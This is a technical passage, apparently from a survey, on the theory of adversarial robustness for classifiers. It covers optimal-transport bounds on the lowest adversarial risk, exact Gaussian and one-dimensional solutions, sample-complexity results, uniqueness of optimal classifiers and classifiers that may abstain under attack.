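D_ε generalises total variation, but it is not a metric, because it can be zero for classes that are not identical and it breaks the triangle inequality. Pydi and Jog give an example with three distributions, each concentrated at a single point: 0, 2ε and 4ε. D_ε is 0 between neighbours, so a classifier can only guess between them, but it is 1 between the outer two, which a classifier can separate perfectly. Unlike with a Wasserstein distance, we therefore can't bound D_ε between two classes by going through a third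 distribution.

Wasserstein distances do give a simpler bound on R*. For any plan and any p ≥ 1 (p here is a number again), the probability of a move longer than 2ε is at most the average of (d(x, x′)/2ε)^p, by Markov's inequality. Taking the best plan gives

R* ≥ ½ [ 1 − (W_p/2ε)^p ].

Pydi and Jog say that bounds of this kind are often too loose to use in practice, and this is true for the road marks. For ε = 1, the bound is zero or negative for every p, although R* is 45%. For ε = 2, R* is 50%, while the bound is 25% with p = 1, about 36% with p = 2 and about 49% with p = 10. Raising p tightens the bound here because even the longest move is shorter than 2ε. If some of the mass has to move further than that, raising p eventually makes the bound useless.

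### What the proofs assume

Bhagoji and colleagues prove the most general version. They give each input x a set N(x) of inputs that the attacker can turn it into, and two inputs conflict if their sets share a member. The sets must be non-empty and closed, and must not suddenly grow as x varies (upper hemicontinuity). The theorem doesn't require a distance, so it covers an attacker who can erase pixels but not restore them. The classifier can be any measurable function, and at least one attains R*. If we allow only a smaller family, such as the networks of one architecture, ½(1 − D_ε) is still a lower bound, but perhaps no member attains it.

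Pydi and Jog use Strassen's theorem to give a shorter proof for distance budgets and classifiers whose region for one class is closed. Requiring a closed region avoids sets without a probability and does not raise the lowest achievable risk. They state the result for separable Hilbert spaces, which may have infinitely many dimensions. However, one lemma assumes that a closed set at distance ε from x always has a point within ε of x, and this can fail in infinitely many dimensions. The assumption holds for images and other inputs with a fixed number of coordinates.

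To conclude that the attacker can make two inputs identical whenever they are at most 2ε apart, we need to assume that any two points have a third point exactly halfway between them. Dohmatob (2020) calls this the midpoint property in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*. Ordinary spaces of images have this property if pixel values can vary continuously, but a yes-or-no feature does not. If "yes" and "no" are 1 apart and ε = ½, they are exactly 2ε apart, but the attacker can't change either of them. For such data, we need to check directly whether the attacker can make two inputs identical.

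Dohmatob proves a general lower bound of the same form, but for distance budgets he counts a conflict only when two inputs are at most ε apart. This bound is valid but too low. Among the eight points, only the pair 2–3 qualifies, so the bound is 1/8 instead of 3/8. He also claims that the bound is exact for distance budgets in spaces with midpoints. The same example contradicts this, since a line has midpoints. Counting pairs up to 2ε apart as conflicts makes the bound exact.

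The attacker sometimes needs to split mass. Suppose all of class 0 is at 0, and class 1 is half at −2ε and half at 2ε. Every input has a conflicting partner, so R* = ½. To make the classes identical, the attacker must send half of class 0 to −ε and half to ε, which a map can't do. An attacker who could use only maps and had to choose one before seeing the classifier could force an error of only ¼. Dohmatob shows that if both classes have densities, maps can bring them as close together as randomised attacks can.

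### Bounds from tails and moments

Computing D_ε requires full knowledge of both classes. Dohmatob's other bounds need only a rough description of how far each class spreads around a centre. Let Δ be the distance between the two centres, and suppose that at most a share α(t) of either class lies further than t from its own centre. Pair the inputs in any way at all. By the triangle inequality, two inputs are within 2ε of each other unless at least one of them is further than ε − Δ/2 from its centre. The probability of this is at most 2α(ε − Δ/2), so for ε ≥ Δ/2,

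R* ≥ ½ − α(ε − Δ/2).

(Dohmatob's own version has (ε − Δ)/2 in place of ε − Δ/2, because of his narrower definition of a conflict.)

A weaker bound requires even less information. If the root-mean-square distance of each class from its centre is s, the same argument with Markov's inequality gives R* ≥ ½(1 − s²/(ε − Δ/2)²) for ε > Δ/2. Every classifier therefore has an error of at least 37.5% when the budget exceeds half the gap between centres by 2s, and at least about 44% when the excess is 3s.

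Dohmatob applies the tail bound to two Gaussian classes in m dimensions, where each coordinate has standard deviation σ and the attacker can change every coordinate by up to ε. One can then take α(t) = 2m·exp(−t²/2σ²). (The printed bound omits the minus sign, without which it would be meaningless.) The error approaches ½ very fast as ε grows, which he describes as an effect of high dimension.

The tail bound is weak in this example. With a thousand dimensions, it guarantees an error of 40% only when ε exceeds Δ/2 by about 4.5σ, and it gets weaker as m grows. The two Gaussians have the same shape, so an attacker with ε = Δ/2 can move both to the midpoint between their centres and force an error of ½, even in one dimension. The bound is more useful for classes whose shapes differ or are mostly unknown.

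### Arguments that start from an existing error

Another body of work explains adversarial examples by concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional distributions, nearly all of the mass lies close to any set that holds a noticeable share of it. So if a classifier gets a noticeable share of inputs wrong, most other inputs are a short move away from an error.

Consider a Gaussian class with standard deviation σ in every direction, and a classifier that gets a share δ of it wrong. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(δ) + ε/σ) of the class lies within Euclidean distance ε of an error, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. For example, if the error is 1% without an attack, an attacker who can move each input by up to 3σ can raise it to at least about 75%. In a thousand dimensions, a typical input is about 32σ from the centre, so 3σ is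 a comparatively small move.

The argument needs errors to start from, so with δ = 0 it gives no bound at any budget, whereas R* can be large even when a classifier makes no ordinary errors. On the eight points, a classifier that answers "class 1" from 2.5 to 5 and from 7 upwards, and "class 0" elsewhere, gets every unaltered point right. The attacker still defeats it on 2, 3 and 6, and no other classifier does better. Dohmatob stresses this difference, as do Bhagoji and colleagues, who add that concentration bounds become informative only above a critical budget, while the transport formula holds for every budget.

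On the other hand, concentration can give a much higher figure for a particular classifier. The 75% in the Gaussian example exceeds the largest possible value of R*, because a classifier that always gives the same answer has an error of only 50%. It gets one class entirely right, and the attacker cannot cause errors in that class by moving its inputs.

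## Exact solutions for Gaussian and one-dimensional classes

To find R* from its formula, we would have to search over every transport plan or every classifier. For some families of distributions, we can instead guess one plan and one classifier. If the plan's lower bound on R* equals the classifier's adversarial risk, both are optimal. In the examples Pydi and Jog solve this way, the classifier is easy to guess, so the main difficulty is finding the plan.

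### Two Gaussian classes

Bhagoji and colleagues apply the method to two equally common Gaussian classes with means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ. The attacker can add ε times any vector from a fixed set to any input. The set must be closed, convex and symmetric about the origin, as it always is when a norm defines the attacker's budget.

For the lower bound, suppose the attacker subtracts one vector z from every input of the first class and adds z to every input of the second. Both classes keep their shape, and their means become ±(μ − z). Let Q(t) be the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t. The Bayes error of the shifted classes is Q(α), where

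α = √[(μ − z)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ − z)]

is the distance from either mean to the midpoint, measured in standard deviations. Pairing the shifted classes wherever they overlap, then undoing the shifts, gives the corresponding transport plan. The attacker wants α to be as small as possible. Minimising it over the allowed shifts is a small convex problem, and the minimum α* gives R* ≥ Q(α*).

For the upper bound, take a linear classifier, which answers "first class" when wᵀx > 0 for some vector of weights w. The attacker's best move against it is to push wᵀx the wrong way as far as the budget allows, by an amount s(w) = max wᵀz. For the first class, wᵀx has mean wᵀμ and standard deviation √(wᵀΣw), so the adversarial risk is

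Q( [wᵀμ − s(w)] / √(wᵀΣw) ).

Now choose w = Σ⁻¹(μ − z*), where z* is the shift that attains α*. If another allowed shift pushed wᵀx further than z* does, moving z* slightly towards it would make α smaller, which is impossible. So s(w) = wᵀz*. The numerator is then wᵀ(μ − z*) = α*² and the denominator is α*, which makes the risk Q(α*). The bounds meet, so R* = Q(α*), and no curved boundary can do better than this flat one. (If the budget covers μ itself, α* = 0 and R* = ½.)

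When the features are independent with unit variance and the budget is Euclidean, the best shift points along μ and α* = ‖μ‖ − ε. The same classifier is then optimal at every budget below ‖μ‖, so robustness does not reduce clean accuracy. This need not hold when the set of allowed shifts has a different shape from the data distribution.

### Weak features and the price of robustness

An ℓ∞ attacker can change every coordinate by up to ε. Keep the features independent with unit variance, and let all the means μ_i be positive. The convex problem splits into one problem per coordinate, with the solution

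z_i = min(μ_i, ε).

The attacker moves each mean μ_i toward zero by ε, or all the way to zero if μ_i is smaller than ε, which leaves max(μ_i − ε, 0). These remainders are the weights of the best classifier, and α*² is the sum of their squares.

Suppose one feature has mean 1, a hundred others have mean 0.2, and ε = 0.2. Without an attack, α² = 1 + 100 × 0.04 = 5, and four fifths of it comes from the weak features. The best clean classifier weights each feature by its mean and has an error of Q(√5), about 1.3%. Under attack, the weak features contribute only noise, because the attacker has moved both of their class means to zero. The classifier's signal falls from 5 to 0.8 while its standard deviation stays at √5, so its error rises to Q(0.36), about 36%.

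The best robust classifier uses only the strong feature, so it discards information that is useful when there is no attack. Its error is Q(0.8), about 21%, under attack and Q(1), about 16%, on clean inputs.

Classifiers between these two give the strong feature a weight of 1 and each weak feature a smaller weight.

| Weight on each weak feature | Clean error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.9% | 21.2% |
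| 0.05 | 3.7% | 23.7% |
| 0.1 | 1.7% | 28.6% |
| 0.2 | 1.3% | 36.0% |

The trade-off between clean error and error under attack is unavoidable here, but its rate varies a lot with the weight. A weight of 0.05 removes three quarters of the robust classifier's clean error and adds only 2.5 points to its error under attack. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.2 adds over seven points to the error under attack and lowers clean error by less than half a point. Someone who expects only occasional attacks would probably not want the classifier that attains R*.

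If the budget is larger than a feature's mean, any positive weight on that feature adds noise and lowers the signal under attack. Bhagoji and colleagues trace such fragile but useful features to the mismatch between the attacker's norm and the geometry of the data. The mismatch also makes the first part of the budget the most damaging. In the example, α* falls from 2.24 to 0.8 as ε goes from 0 to 0.2, but doesn't reach zero until ε = 1.

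*More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) shows that more training data can widen the gap in clean performance between a robustly trained model and an ordinary one. It studies the same Gaussian model under ℓ∞ attack, with a limit on each weight and a linear loss, −y wᵀx with y = ±1, in place of the error rate. If ε exceeds every feature mean, the expected gap grows with every added example. In a small sample, some weak features look stronger than ε by chance, and the robust model keeps them. More data makes these overestimates rarer, so the robust model drops those features, while the ordinary model steadily improves.

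Chen and colleagues find that if ε is below every positive mean, the gap first grows and then shrinks to zero as training data increases. It shrinks to zero because, under their loss, every surviving feature gets the maximum weight. Under 0-1 loss, the best robust weights μ_i − ε are proportional to the best clean weights μ_i only if all the means are equal, so some gap usually remains even with unlimited data.

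### Classes on a line

For two normal classes on a line with the same standard deviation σ and means a distance Δ apart, the Gaussian theorem gives R* = Q((Δ/2 − ε)/σ). The best boundary is the midpoint for every ε below Δ/2. Above Δ/2, the midpoint rule has a risk above ½, so a classifier that always gives the same answer is better. The best rule therefore changes abruptly at ε = Δ/2, although R* is continuous there.

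Pydi and Jog also solve the case of unequal variances. Let both classes have mean 0, and let f be the density of the wider class and g that of the narrower one. The best classifier answers "wide" outside an interval from −b to b, where

f(b + ε) = g(b − ε).

The attacker can defeat the classifier on wide-class inputs up to b + ε from the centre and on narrow-class inputs beyond b − ε. Moving the boundary outwards slightly loses wide-class mass in proportion to f(b + ε) and saves narrow-class mass in proportion to g(b − ε). At the best boundary the loss equals the gain, which gives this condition.

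Near the centre, where the narrow class is denser, the matching plan pairs all the wide-class mass in place. In each tail, it pairs narrow-class mass beyond b − ε with wide-class mass exactly 2ε further out, where there is always enough of it. The strips in between hold equal amounts of both classes, and pairing them in order moves no mass further than 2ε. Together, these pairings cover all the wide-class mass within b + ε of the centre and all the narrow-class mass beyond b − ε. The classifier fails on this same mass, so the upper and lower bounds are equal.

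With standard deviations of 2 and 1, the boundary moves as follows.

| ε | Best boundary b | R* | Risk if b stays at 1.36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.36 | 33.9% | 33.9% |
| 0.5 | 2.35 | 45.5% | 51.9% |
| 1 | 3.57 | 49.4% | 74.1% |

As the budget grows, the best classifier misclassifies more of the wide class to limit errors on the narrow one. At a budget of half a unit, the classifier that is best without an attack already does worse than a constant answer. The gap between matching quantiles of the two classes grows without limit in the tails, so their W∞ distance is infinite and R* never quite reaches ½.

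If the means also differ, the classifier still labels an interval "narrow", but each end satisfies its own version of the balance condition, and the interval is generally not centered on either mean.

Uniform classes are simpler. Suppose one class is uniform on a short interval I and the other on an interval at least as long. The best classifier gives the short class everything within ε of I. It never fails on that class, and it fails on whatever part of the long class lies within 2ε of I, so R* is half of that part's share. (Pydi and Jog's theorem omits the half, but their proof implies it.)

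For example, if the short class runs from 4 to 6 and the long one from 0 to 10, R* is 10% without an attack. With ε = 1, the boundaries move out to 3 and 7, and 60% of the long class lies within 2 of the short one, so R* = 30%. We can check this with a plan that squeezes the long class's mass between 2 and 8 evenly into the interval from 4 to 6. No mass moves further than 2, and the squeezed mass is nowhere denser than the short class, so all of it can be paired with mass from the short class. At ε = 2, the attacker can reach the whole long class and R* is 50%.

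A boundary can also disappear, as it does for some triangular classes, whose densities rise linearly to a peak and then fall linearly. Suppose a narrow triangle runs from −1 to 1 and a wide one from −2 to 6. For small budgets, the best region for the narrow class is an interval, with the wide class on both sides. But the wide class extends only one unit past the narrow one on the left. Once ε reaches ½, every wide-class input in that stretch conflicts with some narrow-class input, and defending the stretch is no longer worth any narrow-class errors. The left boundary then disappears, leaving a single threshold on the right.

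### How many examples a learner needs

So far the classifier has known both distributions. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) asked how many examples it takes to learn them. They use two Gaussian classes with means ±μ in d dimensions and an ℓ∞ attacker. In units where each feature has variance 1, the feature means are typically of size d^(−1/4), up to a constant factor. Each mean is small, but with so many features, a single labelled example can be enough for a clean error of at most 1%.

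Robustness requires more examples. A natural learner flips the sign of the second-class examples and averages all n examples to get its weights w. The clean signal wᵀμ is about √d. The attacker can subtract ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and because each weight is off by about 1/√n, this removes about εd/√n. The classifier therefore withstands the attack only if n is at least of order ε²d, and Schmidt and colleagues prove that this order suffices for budgets somewhat below the typical feature mean. They also prove that every learning algorithm has an expected adversarial risk close to ½ if n is below a constant times ε²d/log d. These bounds left a gap of a factor of log d.

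Bhagoji and colleagues replace both bounds with an exact solution. They assume that nature draws each feature mean from a normal distribution with mean 0 and a known standard deviation τ. After n examples, the learner's best estimate μ̂ is the sum of the sign-adjusted examples divided by n + 1/τ². From the learner's point of view, the next input comes from Gaussian classes centred at ±μ̂, so the Gaussian theorem applies with μ̂ in place of μ. The lowest expected risk of any learner is the average of Q(α*) over all possible training sets. (Their proof leaves out the small extra variance 1/(n + 1/τ²) that comes from the uncertainty in μ̂. Including it means dividing α* by the square root of 1 + 1/(n + 1/τ²), which hardly matters when τ is small.)

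The following approximate values are for 10,000 features, τ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05.

| Examples | Lowest clean error | Lowest error under attack | Error under attack with plain averages as weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 50% | over 99% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 30% | 83% |
| 30 | under 0.001% | 4% | 21% |
| 100 | under 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |

With ten examples, a learner can classify clean inputs almost perfectly, but no learner can get its adversarial risk below 30%. More data would fix this, since R* for the true means is practically zero. In this model, high adversarial risk can therefore result from too little data, even when the classes are far enough apart.

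The table also helps explain the gap between the earlier bounds. The lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues counts only the training sets for which every estimate μ̂_i lies within ε of zero, so that the attacker can erase all the features at once. With ten examples, all 10,000 estimates would have to lie within 1.7 standard deviations of zero, which practically never happens, so the bound is close to zero although the true minimum is 30%. The largest of d normal variables is typically about √(2 log d) standard deviations from zero, which is where the factor log d comes from.

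The upper bound is loose because plain averages give weight to features that the attacker can erase. The best learner subtracts ε from the size of each estimate and drops the features for which the result is zero or negative.

Bhagoji and colleagues do not derive a growth rate for the number of examples needed, but we can estimate one from their formula for τ = d^(−1/4). With n = ε²d/a² examples, each estimate has a standard deviation of about ε/a, so a is roughly the number of standard deviations between zero and ε. Apart from slowly varying factors, α*² is then about n·exp(−a²/2). This α*² becomes large enough to matter when a² is near 2 log n, which means n is near ε²d/(2 log n). If ε is a fixed fraction of the typical feature mean, log n grows in proportion to log d. The lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues therefore appears to have the right order, and dropping the erasable features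 reduces the data needed by a factor of order log d.

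## What the best classifier does where the classes overlap

An attacker can make classes overlap even if the original data do not. The contested region is the set of inputs the attacker can reach from more than one class. In the earlier example of eight equally likely points, class 0 is at 0, 1, 2 and 6, class 1 is at 3, 4, 8 and 9, and ε = 1. Class 0 inputs can end up anywhere from −1 to 3 or from 5 to 7, and class 1 inputs anywhere from 2 to 5 or from 7 to 10. The contested region is the interval from 2 to 3, plus the points 5 and 7.

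The optimal attack moves 1 and 3 to 2, 2 and 4 to 3, and 6 and 8 to 7. Both classes are then equally likely at 2, 3 and 7, so the classifier is wrong half the time there whichever class it picks. Three quarters of the data end up at these points, which gives the error of 3/8. The attack sends nothing to 5, although points from both classes can reach it, because merging 4 and 6 there would leave only one more conflicting pair among the other points.

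The classifier's outputs at 2, 3 and 7 still affect how many errors an attacker can cause. Suppose the classifier outputs class 1 at 2 and class 0 at 3. It does no worse than any other classifier against the attack just described, but the attacker can switch to sending 1 and 2 to 2, and 3 and 4 to 3, and the classifier then gets all four wrong. Frank (2024) shows in *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* that, in general, a classifier and an attack are both optimal exactly when the classifier picks a most likely class at each attacked input and no other allowed attack would cause that classifier more errors.

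### Ties, random answers and refusals

Below, "indecision" means only a tie in the evidence, where an attacked input fits several classes equally well. The tie is a property of the attacked data, so no classifier can remove it. The word can also refer to a randomised answer, where the classifier gives each class a probability and draws its answer accordingly, or to abstention, where it explicitly refuses to name a class. A classifier can give a randomised or a fixed answer whether or not there is a tie. Allowing abstention changes the problem, because someone has to decide how heavily to penalise a refusal.

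In the proof by Bhagoji and colleagues, the symbol ⊥ marks an original input whose label the attacker can change. It does not mean that the classifier abstains, since the classifier still assigns a class to every point.

### Why a fixed rule is enough for two classes

Suppose a classifier outputs "class 1" at x with probability u(x), and the attacker knows u but can't predict the random outcome. The attacker moves a class 0 input to the reachable point where u is largest, and a class 1 input to the reachable point where u is smallest.

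We can get the same error rates by drawing a number t uniformly between 0 and 1 and answering "class 1" wherever u(x) > t. Each fixed t gives a deterministic classifier, which fails on a class 0 input when t is below the largest value of u the attacker can reach from that input. The share of values of t for which this happens equals the randomised classifier's chance of error on that input. The same reasoning works for class 1. The randomised classifier's adversarial risk is therefore the average of the deterministic classifiers' risks, so at least one of them has a risk no higher than the randomised classifier's.

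Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2021) use this relation in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* to replace the search over decision regions with a convex problem over functions u. Thresholding a solution u then gives an optimal deterministic classifier.

On the eight points, a classifier could choose by a fair coin toss throughout the contested region and answer with the only possible class elsewhere. It then misclassifies each of the six points with a conflict half the time, so the risk is again 3/8. For t below ½, the corresponding fixed rule assigns the whole contested region to class 1 and misclassifies points 1, 2 and 6. For larger t, it assigns the region to class 0 and misclassifies points 3, 4 and 8. Randomising spreads the errors over more points without reducing their total. This argument relies on a single scale running from one class to the other,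 and with three classes randomising can reduce the risk.

### Existence, and a choice among optimal classifiers

Without an attacker, we can find the best classifier by choosing the more likely class at each input separately. Under attack, the loss at one input depends on the classifier's answers at every point within ε, as Awasthi, Frank and Mohri stress in *On the Existence of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)*. So it is less obvious that any classifier attains R*, since there might only be classifiers that come ever closer to it.

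The theorem of Bhagoji and colleagues guarantees that an optimal classifier exists for two equally common classes. Awasthi and colleagues prove a stronger result when at least one class has a density, a condition missing from their original paper. Any sequence of decision regions whose risks approach R* has a subsequence whose thickened regions converge, apart from a set of zero volume. The points that belong to infinitely many regions in this subsequence form an optimal region.

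They also show that removing any part of a region too thin to hold a ball of radius ε does not raise the adversarial risk. The attacker can push every input in such a part out of the region, so keeping the part prevents no errors, and it lets the attacker push nearby inputs of the other class into it.

Filling thin gaps can raise the error on unaltered inputs. In the eight-point example, the classifier that assigns class 1 from 2.5 to 5 and from 7 upwards minimizes adversarial risk and makes no errors on unaltered inputs, but its gap between 5 and 7 is too thin to protect the class 0 point at 6. Filling the gap leaves a single threshold at 2.5, which has the same adversarial risk but misclassifies the point at 6 even without an attack.

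If A and B are optimal regions for class 1, so are their union and their intersection. An input within ε of the union is within ε of A or B, and an input within ε of the intersection is within ε of both. The class 0 mass within ε of the union plus the class 0 mass within ε of the intersection is therefore at most the corresponding sum for A and B. The same argument applies to the class 1 mass within ε of the complements, so the risks of the union and the intersection add up to at most 2R*, where R* is the minimum risk. Since neither risk can be below R*, both equal R*.

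Bungert and colleagues use this property, called submodularity, to prove that a smallest and a largest optimal region exist. On the eight points, each optimal classifier loses one of the following sets.

| Points lost under attack | Meeting places given to class 1 |
|---|---|
| 3, 4, 8 | none |
| 3, 4, 6 | 7 |
| 2, 3, 6 | 3 and 7 |
| 1, 2, 6 | 2, 3 and 7 |

*Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) gives a general version of this ordering. Every optimal classifier assigns a point to class 1 if an optimal attack leaves class 1 more likely there, and to the other class if it leaves class 1 less likely. Optimal classifiers can therefore differ only where that attack leaves the two classes equally likely or puts no probability mass.

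### When the optimum is unique

One of Frank's examples shows why uniqueness needs a careful definition. Class 0 makes up a tenth of the data and is spread evenly between −¼ and ¼. Class 1 is spread evenly over the rest of the interval from −1 to 1. For ε between ⅛ and ¼, answering "class 1" everywhere is optimal, with an adversarial risk of 10%. The attacker can't move any class 1 input into the stretch from −¼ + ε to ¼ − ε, but can push every class 0 input out of it. We can therefore assign any part of that stretch, however irregular, to class 0 without changing the adversarial risk.

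Frank treats all these classifiers as equivalent. Two optimal regions are equivalent up to degeneracy if every region between their intersection and their union is also optimal. When both classes have densities and ε > 0, the optimum is unique in this sense exactly when some optimal attack leaves ties with probability zero. (Uniqueness also matters for whether training with a convex surrogate loss is sure to approach R*.)

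Equivalent classifiers can still differ on clean inputs. In this example, giving the whole stretch to class 0 lowers the clean error by (1 − 4ε)/10, which is 5 percentage points at ε = ⅛. (Frank's printed figure is four times as large, and at ε = ⅛ it exceeds class 0's entire share of the data.)

An attack can also create ties in data that had none. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 1, with class 0 three times as likely as class 1 to the left of zero and class 1 three times as likely to the right. The Bayes classifier is unique, with its boundary at zero. For ε up to ⅓, an optimal attack moves inputs from the denser part of each class across zero until the two classes are equally common between −ε and ε. Every threshold in that interval is then optimal. With ε = 0.2, these thresholds all have an adversarial risk of 40%, but their clean error ranges from 25% at zero to 30% at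 either end of the interval. Choosing the optimal classifier with the lowest clean error can therefore achieve R* while avoiding part of the usual loss in clean accuracy.

If two Gaussian classes have the same mean but different variances, and the narrower one has the higher peak after weighting by class frequency, the optimal classifier is unique at every attack budget ε. If the classes have equal variances and frequencies but different means, the optimal classifier is unique only until ε reaches half the distance between the means. At that point, always predicting one class becomes optimal, whichever class it is.

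### How the boundary moves as the budget grows

Bungert and colleagues split the adversarial risk into two parts:

adversarial risk = clean error + ε × perimeter.

The perimeter is the mass of correctly classified inputs that the attacker can push across the boundary, divided by ε, so it depends on how much data lies near the boundary. On the eight points, the threshold at 2.5 has a clean error of 1/8 and exposes two correctly classified points, 2 and 3, to the attacker. The classifier with boundaries at 2.5, 5 and 7 has no clean error but exposes three points. The extra boundaries remove one error and add one exposed point, so each classifier has three points that are either misclassified or exposed.

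When several classifiers tie for the lowest clean error, even a very small attack budget can break the tie. *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning* (2022) shows that, as the budget ε shrinks to zero, optimal robust classifiers approach a Bayes classifier with the smallest perimeter, where perimeter is defined in a suitable limiting sense. The proof needs a regularity condition, which holds if that Bayes classifier has a smooth enough boundary.

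García Trillos and Murray study how the boundary moves as ε grows from zero. Let ρ₀ and ρ₁ be the class densities multiplied by the class frequencies, and let b be the right-hand end of an interval assigned to class 1. An optimal b satisfies the same balance condition as for Gaussian classes with unequal variances:

ρ₁(b − ε) = ρ₀(b + ε).

Differentiating with respect to ε gives an equation for the speed of b. At ε = 0 it is

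db/dε = −(ρ₀′ + ρ₁′)/(ρ₀′ − ρ₁′),

with all slopes taken at b. Class 0 overtakes class 1 at b, so the denominator is positive. The boundary therefore moves towards thinner data, and it moves more slowly where the densities cross steeply.

In another example from Frank, ρ₀ = (1 + x)/6 and ρ₁ = (1 − x)/3 between −1 and 1, so class 1 makes up two thirds of the data. The Bayes classifier assigns points below ⅓ to class 1. The slopes of ρ₀ and ρ₁ are 1/6 and −1/3, so the boundary moves at speed ⅓ and its position is b = (1 + ε)/3.

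In higher dimensions, the boundary's speed also depends on its curvature. If one class occupies a round region surrounded by the other, the strip just outside the boundary has a larger area than an equally wide strip just inside. With evenly spread data, the attacker therefore threatens more of the surrounding class, and making the region slightly smaller reduces the total risk. The curvature term has this effect on every bulge, and for very small ε it tends to make boundaries shorter and smoother. García Trillos and Murray show that the boundary initially moves as it would under an added penalty of ε times its length, weighted by the density of the data.

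Following the boundary from ε = 0 takes much less computation than searching all classifiers, but the result is only guaranteed to be optimal under certain conditions. In one dimension, García Trillos and Murray assume that the densities have continuous slopes and that the weighted densities cross at finitely many points, with different slopes at each crossing. They build a matching transport plan to prove that the boundaries are optimal for every ε up to some positive ε₀. Most mixtures of finitely many Gaussians meet these conditions. If the slopes are equal at a crossing, the equation for the boundary's speed has a zero denominator and is undefined. In higher dimensions, they prove a similar result, assuming that the moving boundary stays regular.

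The method also can't detect when a boundary should disappear. In Frank's example, the risk along the tracked boundary is (2/9)(1 + ε)², while answering "class 1" everywhere has a risk of ⅓. The constant answer has the lower risk once ε exceeds √1.5 − 1, about 0.22, but the tracked boundary still satisfies the balance condition. At ε = 0.4, its risk is about 44%, compared with 33% for the constant answer.

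When the classes lie on a line and have densities, Frank gives a procedure for finding an optimal classifier at any budget. Up to degeneracy, any optimal region consists of intervals longer than 2ε, separated by gaps longer than 2ε. Where the densities are continuous, each endpoint satisfies the balance condition. We can list the possible endpoints, form every allowed set of intervals and compare their risks. If the data occupy a single interval on which both classes are possible almost everywhere, the number of intervals in the optimal region cannot increase as the budget grows.

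Frank also notes that optimal boundaries often stay within ε of the Bayes boundary, and proves that they do for two families of distributions. But for the Gaussian classes with standard deviations 2 and 1, a budget of ε = 1 moves the boundary by more than 2.

### A classifier that may refuse

So far, the classifier has had to name a class for every input. Suppose instead that it must classify unaltered inputs correctly but may refuse altered ones without penalty. The classifier fails on an input if it refuses or misclassifies the unaltered version, or if the attacker can move the input to a point that the classifier assigns to the wrong class.

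Two inputs of different classes now conflict only if they are at most ε apart. Within that distance, the attacker can turn one into the other, so a classifier that labels both originals correctly will give a wrong answer under attack. If they are further apart, the classifier can label each original correctly and refuse in between. In general, for any set of inputs without such conflicts, it can give each input its own class and refuse everywhere else. The earlier pairing argument then gives the lowest error, with ε instead of 2ε as the greatest distance between conflicting inputs.

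On the eight points with ε = 1, only 2 and 3 are close enough to conflict, so the error falls from 3/8 to 1/8. One classifier with this error answers "class 0" up to 2 and between 5 and 7, and "class 1" between 3 and 5 and above 7. It refuses everything above 2 up to and including 3, as well as 5 and 7. Its only error is refusing the original point 3. Dohmatob's bound is exact for this classifier, but too low for one that must always answer.

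In spaces where any two points have a midpoint, the lowest error with free refusals at budget ε therefore equals R* at budget ε/2, so allowing refusals reduces the lowest error as much as halving the attacker's budget.

### Detecting attacks and classifying them

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves one direction of this relation for individual classifiers. A detector here is a classifier that may refuse altered inputs. From any detector that is robust at distance ε, Tramèr constructs a classifier that is robust at distance ε/2.

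Given an input that the attacker may have moved by up to ε/2, the constructed classifier can search every point within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts, and return that point's class. If the detector is robust on the original input, the search will find at least one accepted point, the original itself. Any other accepted point it finds is within ε of the original, so the detector must give it the same class, and the classifier's answer is correct.

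Conversely, we can turn a classifier into a detector by accepting an input only if the classifier gives the same answer everywhere within ε/2 of it. Suppose the classifier is correct everywhere within ε/2 of the original input, and the attacker moves that input by at most ε. The midpoint between the original and altered inputs is within ε/2 of both, so the classifier labels it correctly, and the detector can't accept the altered input with the wrong class.

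Tramèr's reduction is computationally inefficient because it requires checking every nearby image, which is infeasible for a photograph with thousands of pixels. The result therefore doesn't rule out a fast detector for a problem that has no fast robust classifier. The reduction preserves sample complexity, the number of training examples needed, so a detector that learns from little data implies a robust classifier that could do the same with unlimited computation.

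The reduction is still useful for checking claims about detectors. Tramèr applied it to 14 published detector defences and found that the claimed results for 12 of them would imply an inefficient classifier far more robust than the best known at the time. Either those defences contained an unnoticed breakthrough, or their tests overstated how well they worked. The history of broken defences makes the second explanation more likely.

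A classifier with a refusal option can answer correctly on some altered inputs without recognising that they were altered. If the attacker moves 1 to 2 in the eight-point example, the classifier accepts the altered input and correctly answers "class 0". Detecting an alteration can be much harder. *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Random Samples* (Smirnov, 2024) considers an attacker who sees a large sample of standard normal measurements and can raise or lower each by a fixed amount, or leave it unchanged. If the amount is one standard deviation, the attacker can change about 99% of the measurements and still produce a sample that looks freshly drawn. No test can then detect the attack much better than guessing, even if the defender knows the attacker's strategy. If the attacker has to choose the changes before seeing the data, changing every measurement by one standard deviation doubles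 the average squared value, which makes the attack detectable.

### The cost of refusals

Refusals can reduce performance on clean inputs. On the eight points, any classifier that gets every clean input right must answer "class 0" at 2 and "class 1" at 3. The attacker can then move either point onto the other, so the error under attack is at least 2/8. To reach 1/8, the classifier must fail on one of the two points even without an attack.

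Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, find a trade-off between clean performance and robustness for two-class problems, regardless of how the classifier chooses which inputs to refuse. They also observe it numerically with more than two classes on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images.

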